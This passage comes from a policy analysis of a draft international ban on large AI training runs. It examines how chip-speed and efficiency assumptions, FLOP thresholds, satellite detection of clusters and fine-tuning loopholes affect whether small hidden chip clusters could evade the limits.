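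These results depend heavily on several assumptions. With the draft's faster chip speeds, the 67 days fall to 27. If the computation needed for training fell tenfold each year instead of threefold, they would fall to less than two days. If many of the efficiency improvements worked only in very large runs, a run on 16 chips would gain much less from them.

The choice of 10²⁴ FLOP matters even more. Models above that level already exist and haven't caused a catastrophe, so crossing it reduces the safety margin but isn't necessarily a disaster. If the danger began at the size of Grok 4's training run, 16 chips would need about 2,500 years to reach it. Three years of threefold annual progress would cut that to about 90 years.

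A higher limit would also make the search much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals that ban only runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁷, a hidden group would need 79,000 chips to finish a banned run within a year, compared with 79 at 10²⁴. Satellites have a good chance of finding a site with 79,000 chips unless its owner makes an effort to hide it. A government choosing between these limits has to weigh its uncertainty about what a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might do against the difficulty of finding a cluster that fits in a shipping container.

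The example also assumes that everyone trains models from scratch, but someone could download an existing model and train it further. The draft bans more than 10²³ FLOP of such training, an amount that 16 unmonitored chips could do in six months. If the models that companies already run can do much of the research needed to build better ones, a limit on training would not restrict that research.
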